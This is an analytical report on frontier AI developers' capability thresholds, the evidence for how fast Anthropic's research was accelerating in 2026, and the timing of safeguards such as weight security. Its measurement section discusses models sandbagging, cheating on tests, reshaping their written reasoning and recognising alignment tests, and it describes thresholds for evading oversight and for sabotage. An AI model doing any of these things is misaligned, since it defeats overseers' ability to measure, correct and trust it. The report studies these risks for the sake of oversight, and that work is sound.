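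OpenAI's caution is understandable, because a threshold that nobody can test for is of limited use. Google DeepMind nevertheless set a tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to get around basic oversight and to discover relevant facts about the setting it is running in. A model reaches this level when the company "cannot rule out" that the model could significantly undermine human control. The developer therefore has to show that the ability is absent, which is reasonable for an ability it cannot measure well.

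To give developers more than one warning, Matteo Pistillo and Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, propose dividing each dangerous capability into precursor capabilities in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024). These are lesser abilities that a model would probably show before reaching the dangerous one. They sort the precursors into zones by how close each is to the final capability, which they call a red line. In the biological example, answering specialist questions might fall in a distant zone, diagnosing failed experiments in a nearer one, and guiding a novice through a whole harmless project in the nearest.

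Each zone comes with a duty to share information. A developer whose own tests revealed a precursor would report it immediately to a government AI safety institute, before releasing the model. The institute would protect the information more strictly in zones closer to the red line.

Several warnings are better than one if the first is ambiguous, as Anthropic's biology tests were. But the zones assume that abilities arrive in roughly the expected order. Models are often good at tasks that people find hard but weak at easier ones, so a model could skip a zone, or stay in the nearest one for years because it lacks one last skill. A developer should treat the zones as a hypothesis and revise them if models acquire abilities in a different order.

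### How three companies define their thresholds

The definitions in the table come from Anthropic's version 3.4 (July 2026), OpenAI's version 2 (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's version 3.1 (April 2026). OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would change its version. It also has a document for its legal duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, but it still uses the Preparedness Framework to define its own approach to the most serious risks.

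| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological weapons | Can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use them | High: gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Novel biological weapons | Can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts | Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a regulated or new one with no human help | No separate level |
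| Cyberattacks | No threshold | High: "removes existing bottlenecks" to attacks on a larger scale. Critical: attacks hardened targets unaided | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Automated AI research | Could replace all research staff, or progress doubles because of automation | High: like an engineering assistant for every researcher. Critical: a "superhuman research-scientist agent", or a fivefold speed-up | Progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", or a model that can do the work of "any team" |

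The three companies agree most closely on known biological weapons. All three are concerned with help to people without great expertise or resources, and rely on judgment to decide how much help calls for action.

For novel weapons, Anthropic is the most specific about who would use the model. It describes a team with millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from top programmes. Without the model, the team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The weapon would have to be able to do at least as much damage as COVID-19. At OpenAI's Critical level, the user is an expert, but a model also reaches that level if it can carry out the whole production process through connected equipment.

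Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, even though the company puts strong cyber safeguards on its general releases. The policy covers only the catastrophic risks that Anthropic prioritises most, and the company has other rules for other dangers. But outsiders cannot point to any threshold written in advance that requires those safeguards. OpenAI had such a threshold, so outsiders could hold the company to it in 2026.

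The definitions of automated research vary most. Anthropic counts models that could replace its research staff at up to about five times the cost, while Google DeepMind requires "approximately comparable" costs. A model that did the work for three times the price would meet Anthropic's condition on cost but probably not Google's. Anthropic's definition covers every research scientist and research engineer in the company, whereas Google's "any team" could mean either that automating one team is enough or that the model must be able to automate each team.

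The consequences of reaching a threshold also differ. OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development at a Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that at the threshold for automated research, Anthropic commits to pursue the relevant goals on its public safety roadmap.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

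Under version 3.4, Anthropic will treat this threshold as crossed if its models could fully substitute for its entire research staff at competitive cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress that is probably related to automation.

Anthropic will conclude that progress has accelerated dramatically if it sees or expects twice the normal rate of progress in overall AI capabilities. "Normal" means both the rate it would have expected and the fastest rate it has observed over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that further progress seems likely to bring greater acceleration.

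Doubling the rate means fitting two normal years of progress into one. Anthropic's example is a normal year in which computing power grows 3-fold and algorithms become 3 times as efficient. Together these give

3 × 3 = 9

so effective compute grows 9-fold. A second normal year would multiply it by 9 again, and a year at the doubled rate therefore gives

9 × 9 = 81

One might have expected 18. But growth of this kind compounds, so doubling the rate squares the yearly factor.

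Anthropic warns that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress. By its figures, algorithmic efficiency and computing power each normally grow 3-fold a year, so effective compute grows 9-fold. Suppose AI tools double the rate at which algorithms improve but do nothing to increase the supply of chips. Algorithms then become 9 times as efficient in a year, computing power still grows 3-fold, and effective compute grows 27-fold, which is as much progress as a year and a half used to bring. Doubling the rate of progress would require 81-fold growth. For algorithms alone to make up the difference, they would have to become 27 times as efficient in a year, which is three times their normal rate. Doubling researchers' productivity may not even double the rate at which algorithms improve, since many ideas can't be tested until computing power is available.

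The July revision also established that the threshold is not crossed if AI is doing a great deal of the work but overall progress is no faster. Suppose good ideas have become harder to find, so that progress would have fallen to half its old rate without AI, and AI tools bring it back to normal. AI has doubled the pace compared with what it would have been, but Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed. It argues that the trend may continue if the two effects keep offsetting each other. The threshold is meant to catch the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which better AI builds better AI at an increasing rate. So even a much higher METR estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research would not by itself show that the threshold had been crossed.

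This makes sense for a threshold about runaway progress. But a company in that position would depend on AI for half of its progress, and its models would have many chances to interfere with the work. Anthropic covers that danger with a separate threshold, for models that have extensive access to sensitive systems and could plausibly commit sabotage with catastrophic results.

### Precise and broad definitions

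A precise threshold lets outsiders check whether a developer has kept its word, but it may miss the danger it was meant to catch. Broadening the threshold makes that less likely, but then people can argue about whether a model has reached it.

OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement contains one definition of each type, and a model needs to meet only one of them. The precise definition requires that an improvement as large as the one from OpenAI's o1 model to its o3 model take about four weeks, a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and that this pace last for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator. If "several" means three, the company would have made fifteen months of progress at the 2024 rate before it could confirm that a model had met the definition.

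The broad definition, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", is meant to give earlier warning. But *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI never defines the term. AI already outperforms people at some narrow tasks, and if OpenAI means something different in kind, it should state the criterion. The essay also objects to OpenAI judging whether a model has reached the level. The vague definition makes this problem worse because it gives OpenAI more freedom in making that judgment.

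Google DeepMind's phrase about expected harm "at severe scale" is broad in another way. It includes the danger itself in the definition, so it can hardly target the wrong thing. But applying it requires estimating how much harm a model would add, and well-informed people could give very different answers. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, describes the April 2026 edition as an improvement but notes that it still relies on internal judgment, with limited external accountability.

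In October 2024 Anthropic stopped specifying tests in advance and instead required an argument that a model was far enough from each capability threshold. It had found that tests chosen beforehand could miss new risks or be much too strict. The company concedes that developers may have very different ideas of what makes a good argument.

A developer can use both types for different purposes. The broad definition describes the danger, and a precise trigger determines who has the burden of proof. Once a model reaches the trigger, the developer treats it as dangerous unless it can show otherwise. If a model has not reached the trigger, critics can still argue that it meets the broad definition. OpenAI did something similar with Astra. It tightened its security because it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level, and more than three weeks later it concluded that the model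 had. For automated research, Anthropic grants that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter safeguards.

### The dispute over moved thresholds

Critics complain that developers rewrite their thresholds as their models approach them. The record gives them plenty of material. In October 2024 Anthropic took its threshold for autonomous replication, a model's ability to survive and spread without human help, and turned it into a "checkpoint" that leads to more testing and faster preparation but does not automatically require stronger safeguards. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it had built models at the current one. In 2026 it changed its threshold for automated research in April and again in July, and its threshold for novel weapons in May. (Its February rewrite also removed its promise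 to pause, which is a change to the commitment and not to the definitions.)

OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025 and now handles it through other policies. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz objected that the company was downgrading or excluding key areas of risk, and warned that OpenAI's own list of changes was incomplete. In August 2026, eleven days after announcing that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it needed a broader approach than its current framework. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported this as an admission that the framework no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building.

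In *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* (2025), Michael Dickens suggests that developers act as if they had written if-then commitments several years ago, and adopt whatever precautions they would have promised then. He thinks current models already do things that would have counted as alarming then, and that developers should therefore pause until safety researchers agree on what precautions are needed.

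The usual reply is that people wrote the early definitions without knowing enough. Anthropic explains that it chose autonomous replication partly to have some threshold while it worked out what the threats were. It later decided that the ability, at the level it had first considered, did not warrant the stronger safeguards. Dickens's proposal is particularly vulnerable to this reply because nobody wrote most of the commitments he has in mind. Someone in 2020 might have proposed stopping when a machine could pass for a human in conversation, which would have been a poor guide to whether it could help build a weapon. The proposal is stronger when applied to thresholds that companies did publish.

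Some of the revisions made the frameworks stricter. Anthropic added its first threshold for AI research in the same update that demoted autonomous replication. Google DeepMind extended its framework to lesser harms by adding tracked levels, and in the same edition it raised the security it recommends for models that reach its biological and cyber thresholds. OpenAI kept its definition of Critical cyber capability unchanged, and in September 2026 it applied to Astra the same two conditions it had published in April 2025.

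But ignorance does not justify every change to a threshold. A developer learns most about a threshold when its models get close to it, which is also when the developer has the most reason to avoid crossing it. Honest learning and self-interest therefore lead to revisions at the same time. Anthropic's July revision, for example, is well reasoned, and it also resolved an open question in the way that makes the threshold harder to cross.

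Developers could make such changes easier to trust by rating the current model under both the old and new wording, publishing both results, and basing decisions on the new wording only from the next model onwards. This would take little extra work because the developer already has the evidence. If the ratings differed, everyone could see what the developer stood to gain from the change and judge its reasons with that in mind.

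## Measuring how close a developer is

A capability threshold is useful only if the developer can tell where its models stand relative to it. For most dangerous capabilities, nobody can measure this directly, so developers estimate it from indirect evidence: exam questions, long practical tasks, trials comparing people working with and without a model, records of their own productivity, and trends in scores across many tests. Each kind of evidence can mislead, and the different kinds often conflict.

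### Elicitation and what a test can prove

What a test proves depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. Asking a question once and recording the answer involves almost no elicitation. Serious testers give the model tools, many attempts and a large budget, try different instructions, and use extra training to stop the model from refusing. The budget matters because AI agents often do better when testers spend more on running them. In METR's *Notes*, a series of short research updates, Tom Cunningham surveys ways of comparing agents whose performance changes with spending.

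Poor elicitation does the most damage when a model fails a test, because the developer may take the failure as proof of safety. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company sees a 20% chance that its new model could guide a novice to a biological weapon, and gives the model a biology quiz. A model with that ability would pass 99 times in 100, because it could hardly guide anyone without knowing the material. A harmless model would pass 70 times in 100, because most of the answers are in textbooks. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous falls to

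(0.2 × 0.01) / (0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 0.8%

If it passes, the chance rises only to

(0.2 × 0.99) / (0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.7) ≈ 26%

The company can use the quiz to rule out danger but not to confirm it. With poor elicitation, it can't rule out danger either. If a dangerous model would fail the quiz one time in five because the testers made little effort to draw out its abilities, a failure lowers the chance that the model is dangerous from 20% to only about 14%.

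The developer also has to test its unreleased models. Its own staff and agents use them, sometimes for months, and someone could steal their weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* mentions one such model, called Model 2, which Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 and does not plan to release. Anyone who used product launches to judge how close Anthropic was to dangerous capabilities would have missed this model.

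### Question sets and long tasks

Question sets are the quickest tests. A developer can give a model a few hundred questions, mark the answers automatically and have a score the same day, so it can test every new version and compare models over several years. But a score mostly shows what a model knows, not whether it could notice from a novice's confused description that a cell culture has gone wrong. If the questions have leaked into the training data, the model may remember the answers. Question sets also become saturated, meaning models score so near the maximum that the test no longer separates a good model from a better one.

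Long tasks are closer to real work. The developer gives the model a job that would take a skilled person hours or days, such as speeding up a large program, and lets it work alone. METR summarises these results as a "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Because the horizon grows exponentially, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses its logarithm when looking for changes in the trend.

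Anthropic has tests like this for its own research. Tom's Hardware reported that Claude succeeded on 76% of the company's hardest and least specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another test measures how much each new model can speed up some training code. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview, then unreleased, had made the code run about 52 times as fast.

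That does not make research 52 times as fast, because researchers do much besides speeding up code. Automatic marking can also overstate a model's ability. A March 2026 study in METR's *Notes* examined agents' solutions to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems with automatic checks. The software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the checks. METR adds that the agents might do better with more elicitation or human feedback, so the study does not show that half of their work is useless.

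As models improve, testing them requires longer tasks, and timing people on those tasks takes more work. In March 2026, METR's researchers held an exercise imagining models with a time horizon of about 200 hours. If three people each attempted 50 tasks of that length, the attempts would take 30,000 hours in total, or about fifteen years of one person's work. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

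### Controlled trials and the zone of ambiguity

A controlled trial measures how much a model helps people, while the other tests provide only indirect evidence. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to work with or without the model, give both groups the same tasks, and compare the results. In biology, these are harmless laboratory tasks that require some of the skills needed to make a weapon.

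The main weakness of these trials is their small size. Suppose 10 of 60 volunteers succeed with the model and 6 of 60 succeed without it. The usual 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about -5 to +19 percentage points, so the model might slightly hinder volunteers or nearly triple their success rate. Trials need to be even larger when successes are rare. If the developer's threshold is a rise from 1 success in 100 to 3 in 100, a trial needs about 760 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Elicitation matters here too, because volunteers who have never learned to use the model well will get less out of it than a determined attacker would.

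Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity" in biology lies between quick tests, which its models pass, and a laboratory trial that was inconclusive and already out of date when it ended. The delay would be a problem even if the result were clear. If an old model helped novices, a more capable one probably does too, but if the old model didn't help, the new one still might. A slow trial can therefore at best rule danger in for the current model. A quick test can at best rule it out, so when a model passes the quick tests and its predecessor had no clear effect in the laboratory, the developer can't rule danger in or out. Anthropic published its assessments of Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 about ten weeks apart, and at that pace a six-month trial would end at least two models late. Researchers could run a rolling trial in which each new volunteer gets the newest model, but then fewer people would use any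 one model, and the groups in the original trial were already too small.

### What a company can learn from its own work

A developer can observe automated AI research in its own offices, which gives it evidence that it lacks for weapons. The simplest measure is output. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each of the company's engineers was producing eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as before AI did much of the writing. It calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain in productivity, because counting lines ignores their quality.

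Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) estimated what the eightfold figure means for research. He assumed that the new code is as good as the old and no more verbose. Under standard economic models, coding agents alone would then have more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree with him. The assumption about quality is a large one, given how much test-passing code human maintainers would reject.

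Companies also ask their staff how much AI helps. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report in May and found that its staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, the questions were poorly framed, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's earlier research had also shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research, but only because other evidence had since appeared. It also pointed out that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

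The meaning of a figure such as "four times as productive" is often unclear. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggests a strict meaning, under which Anthropic would be equally happy with its AI tools or with no AI and staff who did four hours of work in every hour, including the hours they spend thinking and in meetings. Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were that useful.

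By October 2026, Anthropic's staff were giving a much higher figure: their average estimate, in informal polls on the company's chat system, was that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that they voted with emoji and that METR considered the result very loose evidence. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still wait days for the computers to run it, and may learn nothing from it.

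### Trends in overall capability

To see whether overall progress is speeding up, researchers combine many tests into one index and plot each model's score against its date. The best known is Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, and Anthropic has its own version, the AECI. If an index rose 10 points a year until some date and 19 points the following year, progress on it sped up by a factor of 1.9.

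The weak point of such an index is its scale. Nobody knows whether the step from 140 to 150 is as large as the step from 130 to 140, because that depends on how the tasks are spread in difficulty. If the hard tasks are closer together in difficulty than the scale implies, the 19 points might really be worth 12, and the speed-up would be only 1.2 times.

Even a real jump may not last. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, considers whether Anthropic used more computing power on it than the trend would predict. Leaked information had placed the model in a new tier, larger than the company's Opus models. If extra computing power explains the jump, progress might slow again once computing power returned to its trend. The analysis also suggests that Anthropic may tune its models more to its internal tests, which would make its scores higher than those Epoch AI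 would measure.

Leaving out unreleased models can hide a change of pace. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) says that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue for a single jump at Mythos and no other change. He thinks the internal models rule out that argument. Anthropic's estimate in the system card for one of its Haiku models was about 1.7 times the old pace, and including the newer internal models raised it to about 1.9.

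### How fast Anthropic's research was going in 2026

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August 2026, covering the period up to 15 July. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company wrote that Claude was producing a "large majority" of the code it merged into its production systems, and that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". It kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary with an interest in cybersecurity, notes that the company was less confident in this rating than before because its best task-based tests had become saturated.

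METR read a private version of the report, which was less definite. In that version, according to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that it "seems plausible" that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

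METR was right about this. The public sentence accurately reported the central estimate, but it would have been just as accurate if the figure had been 1.2, so readers could not tell that Anthropic was almost at its own threshold.

From 12 August to 29 October, METR also carried out a broader investigation at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI. They had scores for unreleased models but did not ask to use those models. They dated each model by the day most employees could use it, which put internal and public models on the same timeline.

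METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The table shows how much the estimate varies with the method, using figures that Bot Mutiny and Brinsa report.

| Method | Speed compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
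|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The same scores under other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Main analysis with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgment, including evidence the public cannot see | About 2 times; METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 |

The interval in the first row covers only uncertainty about each model's score, not uncertainty about which models belong in the analysis or about the spread of task difficulty. METR thought most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. It suggested that the figure might be lower with other developers' models because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. A slow period at Anthropic before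 late 2025 would also make the change look bigger than it was.

Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers go faster. The removed material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could list what was missing and state its main conclusions, but it said readers have to trust its judgment "much more than would be ideal". METR had evidence beyond the 1.9, but outsiders can't tell how much it strengthened the case.

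### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, though it was very unsure. It thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. The people it interviewed disagreed. Brinsa mentions one researcher who said staff used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas, and another who thought the biggest cause was probably hiring.

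The 80% helps to show that "twice as fast as before" is different from "twice as fast as without AI". If progress went from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 0.8 of the increase, it would have reached 1.2 without AI. By this simple reckoning AI multiplied the pace by

2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.7

Benzinga read Anthropic's August statement as a comparison with working without AI. On that reading, the statement could still have been true in October, even with progress at twice its earlier rate.

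Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that METR gave AI too much credit. Karthik Tadepalli's objection concerns the computing power that researchers use for experiments, which is separate from the power that goes into training the final model. A company whose researchers have become faster has good reason to buy them more of it. He uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress in software is proportional to

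labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

If labour and compute both double, progress doubles. If only labour doubles, progress rises by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. That 46% increase is slightly less than half of the 100% increase from doubling both. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the speed-up falls below 50% once the extra computing power is counted.

His argument depends on Anthropic having expanded its experiments as much as its incentives would suggest. If he is right, AI is driving less of the progress than METR thought, and limits on computing power could slow a company down. But nearly half of the progress might still be the "substantial part" that Anthropic's threshold requires.

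Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, started from METR's result and worked backwards to what it implies about researchers. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the redacted evidence. Computing power for training was not growing any faster, so for overall progress to double, improvements in algorithms had to come perhaps two to three times as fast. Those improvements need both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, progress rises with the square root of labour. Algorithms that improve two to three times as fast therefore need between

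2² = 4 and 3² = 9

times as much labour. Cotra then raises the figure to about 10, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

She observes that 10 is surprisingly close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported. The agreement is weaker than it seems, because the 12 comes from an emoji poll and she calls the 10 very uncertain. If Anthropic also expanded its experiments, as Tadepalli expects, its researchers would need much less help from AI to produce the same progress.

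### Whether Anthropic had met its threshold

METR calls Anthropic's threshold for automated research an early-warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considered it "plausible" that those models had crossed the threshold by then. Both judgments can be right, because Anthropic set the threshold to catch the beginning of runaway progress, before the worst dangers arise.

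Cotra went further and wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. Her reading is reasonable, but METR's measurements don't establish it. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks rather than the overall capabilities the threshold concerns. The threshold also compares progress with the fastest rate Anthropic had sustained without much help from AI, so a slow baseline period would make METR's figure too high. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 also extends well below and above 2.

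Anthropic had reason to settle the matter because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. In the first week of November, it warned investors in its S-1, the document American companies file before such a sale, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it told them that it had met the threshold, based on models it expected to have. But in the system card for Mythos 5.2, its newest model, it said that model fell short of the threshold.

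The two statements are compatible because the system card concerns one model, while the statement to investors concerned the company's progress. Cotra points out that a company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the normal rate. Anthropic can therefore meet it by expecting its next models to speed up research enough, even though Mythos 5.2 does not.

Counting expectations is sensible in an early-warning threshold, because otherwise the warning would come late. It also meant that Anthropic did not have to decide whether the true figure in October was 1.9 or 2.1. But as a result, someone who reads only the system cards will think the company is further from the threshold than the company itself believes.

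Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had predicted a much smaller speed-up for the year, of 1.15 to 1.3 times, and that Anthropic had estimated at least 1.5 times in the system card for Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's findings. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) considers the central finding significant despite its limitations, partly because METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

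A company also meets the threshold if models can replace its whole research staff, but METR's findings are evidence against this. Bot Mutiny reports METR's view that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life" that such contributions might come soon. The pace could still have doubled, because a model that cannot run a research project can still write the code for fifty experiments that a person has thought of.

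### Signs that an estimate is unreliable

Saturation is easy to spot because scores are near the top of the scale. A model that gets 97% on a test could be slightly better than the test requires or far better, so its developer can no longer tell from the score how close the model is to a dangerous capability. Anthropic had this problem with its best research tasks in August, and METR found in November that the benchmarks behind the AECI were also becoming saturated. A developer that still rates a risk "low" once its tests are saturated needs to explain what other evidence it is using.

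A low score is suspect if the developer doesn't describe its elicitation. Readers should be able to find out how much the testers spent, which tools the model had, how many attempts it made, and whether anyone read the transcripts. A model may also do badly on purpose. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it had an AI system review the model's written reasoning for signs of this, and OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about whether the results could be misleading. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. The review also found many cases of cheating, which can inflate a score.

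That check works only while a model's written reasoning accurately reflects its actual reasoning, and this may not last. In an April 2026 experiment described in METR's *Notes*, researchers gave four models a small amount of extra training in following instructions about how to write their reasoning. On tasks unlike those in the training, the models then followed such instructions 8.8% of the time, up from 2.9% before.

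Models are also getting better at recognising tests. In a November 2026 study for METR, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor had AI agents examine 19 tests of alignment, which look for bad behaviour, and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap. A model that recognises an alignment test might behave well only during the test, and one that recognises a capability test could deliberately fail it. The study shows that models can tell the tests apart, but not that they change their behaviour in these ways.

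Hidden evidence is the hardest problem for outsiders, because they cannot tell how much it matters. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February argument relied substantially on nonpublic material, including internal research tests, a staff survey and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. A company may have good reasons to keep such material from its rivals, but it can still publish its central estimate and the range around it. In August, Anthropic told the public only whether its estimate was above or below 2.

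## Preparing safeguards in time

Most safeguards take months to build, so a developer has to use uncertain measurements to decide when to start. If it waits until a test clearly shows a dangerous capability, it will have to either hold the model back or run it without safeguards until they are ready.

### When to start

A simple timing rule is to start work on a safeguard once the capability could credibly arrive within the safeguard's lead time, which is the time it takes to get the safeguard working.

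Suppose, with invented figures, that a company's models can complete tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours. The company has set its threshold at 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, and the length of task doubles every four months. Getting from 12 hours to 160 takes

log₂(160 / 12) ≈ 3.7 doublings

so the models will reach the threshold in about 15 months. If AI starts to speed up the research and the doubling time falls to two months, they will get there in about 7.5.

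| Safeguard (invented lead time) | Latest start if task length doubles every 4 months | Latest start if it doubles every 2 months |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse filter (6 months) | In 9 months | In 6 weeks |
| Records of internal AI use (9 months) | In 6 months | 6 weeks ago |
| Security upgrade (18 months) | 3 months ago | 10.5 months ago |

The company doesn't know which pace to expect, so it should plan for the faster one if it is credible. That means work on the filter can wait six weeks, but work on the other two safeguards should already have begun. Whether the company may ignore the chance of an early arrival depends on how likely it is and what the safeguard costs, as in the earlier rule for weighing precautions. The company also has to account for the age of its measurements. If its last full test was three months ago, every date in the table moves three months closer.

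The security upgrade is late at either pace, but the company can still start it now and plan to restrict any model that crosses the threshold before the upgrade is finished.

It could also have made an early start cheaper by preparing the safeguards first and switching them on only when needed. *What AI companies should do*, from AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, recommends this for "extreme security", meaning enough to stop a top-priority operation by a leading state. Working under such security is expensive and not yet necessary, so the paper proposes that companies prepare until they could switch it on within about three months. They would do the slow physical work first, such as building or refitting data centres, because AI will be able to help with much of the rest by the time it is needed. AI Lab Watch roughly estimates that extreme security would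 take at most $10 billion to set up and $10 billion a year to run, and would slow research by at most 75%. Most of the spending and slowdown would come only once the company switched it on.

AI Lab Watch doubts that an if-then commitment is enough for a safeguard that takes this long to put in place. A company can sincerely promise not to build a very dangerous model until its weights are secure, and still have no secure facility for them when it becomes able to build the model.

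### Protecting the weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without any of the developer's filters, so the other protections against misuse depend on keeping the weights secure. The usual scale for weight security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute. The scale has five levels, and each is meant to stop a stronger attacker than the last.

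| RAND level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Skilled individuals looking for an easy target |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | Those states' top-priority operations |

*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the third level on Anthropic's own scale of AI Safety Levels (ASLs). At this level, nobody can access the model weights without a second person's approval, staff computers run only approved software, and the company limits how fast data can leave its systems. The speed limit works because the weights are very large. In a hypothetical case, a thief copying one terabyte through a connection capped at one megabyte per second would need more than eleven days, giving the company time to notice.

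These protections target criminals, activist hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, an outside commentary on the company's risk report, Anthropic says no frontier developer can yet keep such attackers out. Anthropic also expects this to get harder because it is adding computing power at many suppliers whose security varies, and blocking other ways to access a model makes stealing it more attractive.

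RAND concluded in 2024 that security level 5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. A leading state can recruit or threaten employees, tamper with equipment before it arrives, and exploit flaws that nobody else knows about in software the company buys. No company can vet its staff as an intelligence service does, or inspect every factory that supplies it. In its current policy, Anthropic recommends roughly level 4 security across the whole industry for the most dangerous capabilities, but says it cannot commit to following its industry-wide recommendations on its own.

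Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of goals with target dates, gives some idea of how long safeguards take to prepare. In May 2026 the company doubted that it could run its work on isolated networks within one or two years. It also postponed the first phase of its research on extreme security from May to September so that the same people could work on ordinary improvements. By 19 October it had a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security, and had used it mostly to find out how much productivity would fall. It had not put comparable effort into physical security.

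By Anthropic's own dates, some of this work will be late. Its roadmap says it is plausible that, from early 2027, the company's models could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams. The broad programme of ordinary security improvements is due by 1 July 2027. This delay would not break a promise, because Anthropic said only that it expected to have met "most" of its goals by the time the capability arrived. But it told investors in November that it had already met its threshold for automated research, nearly eight months before the security target. Since the threshold is an early warning, the work may still be finished before the worst dangers arrive.

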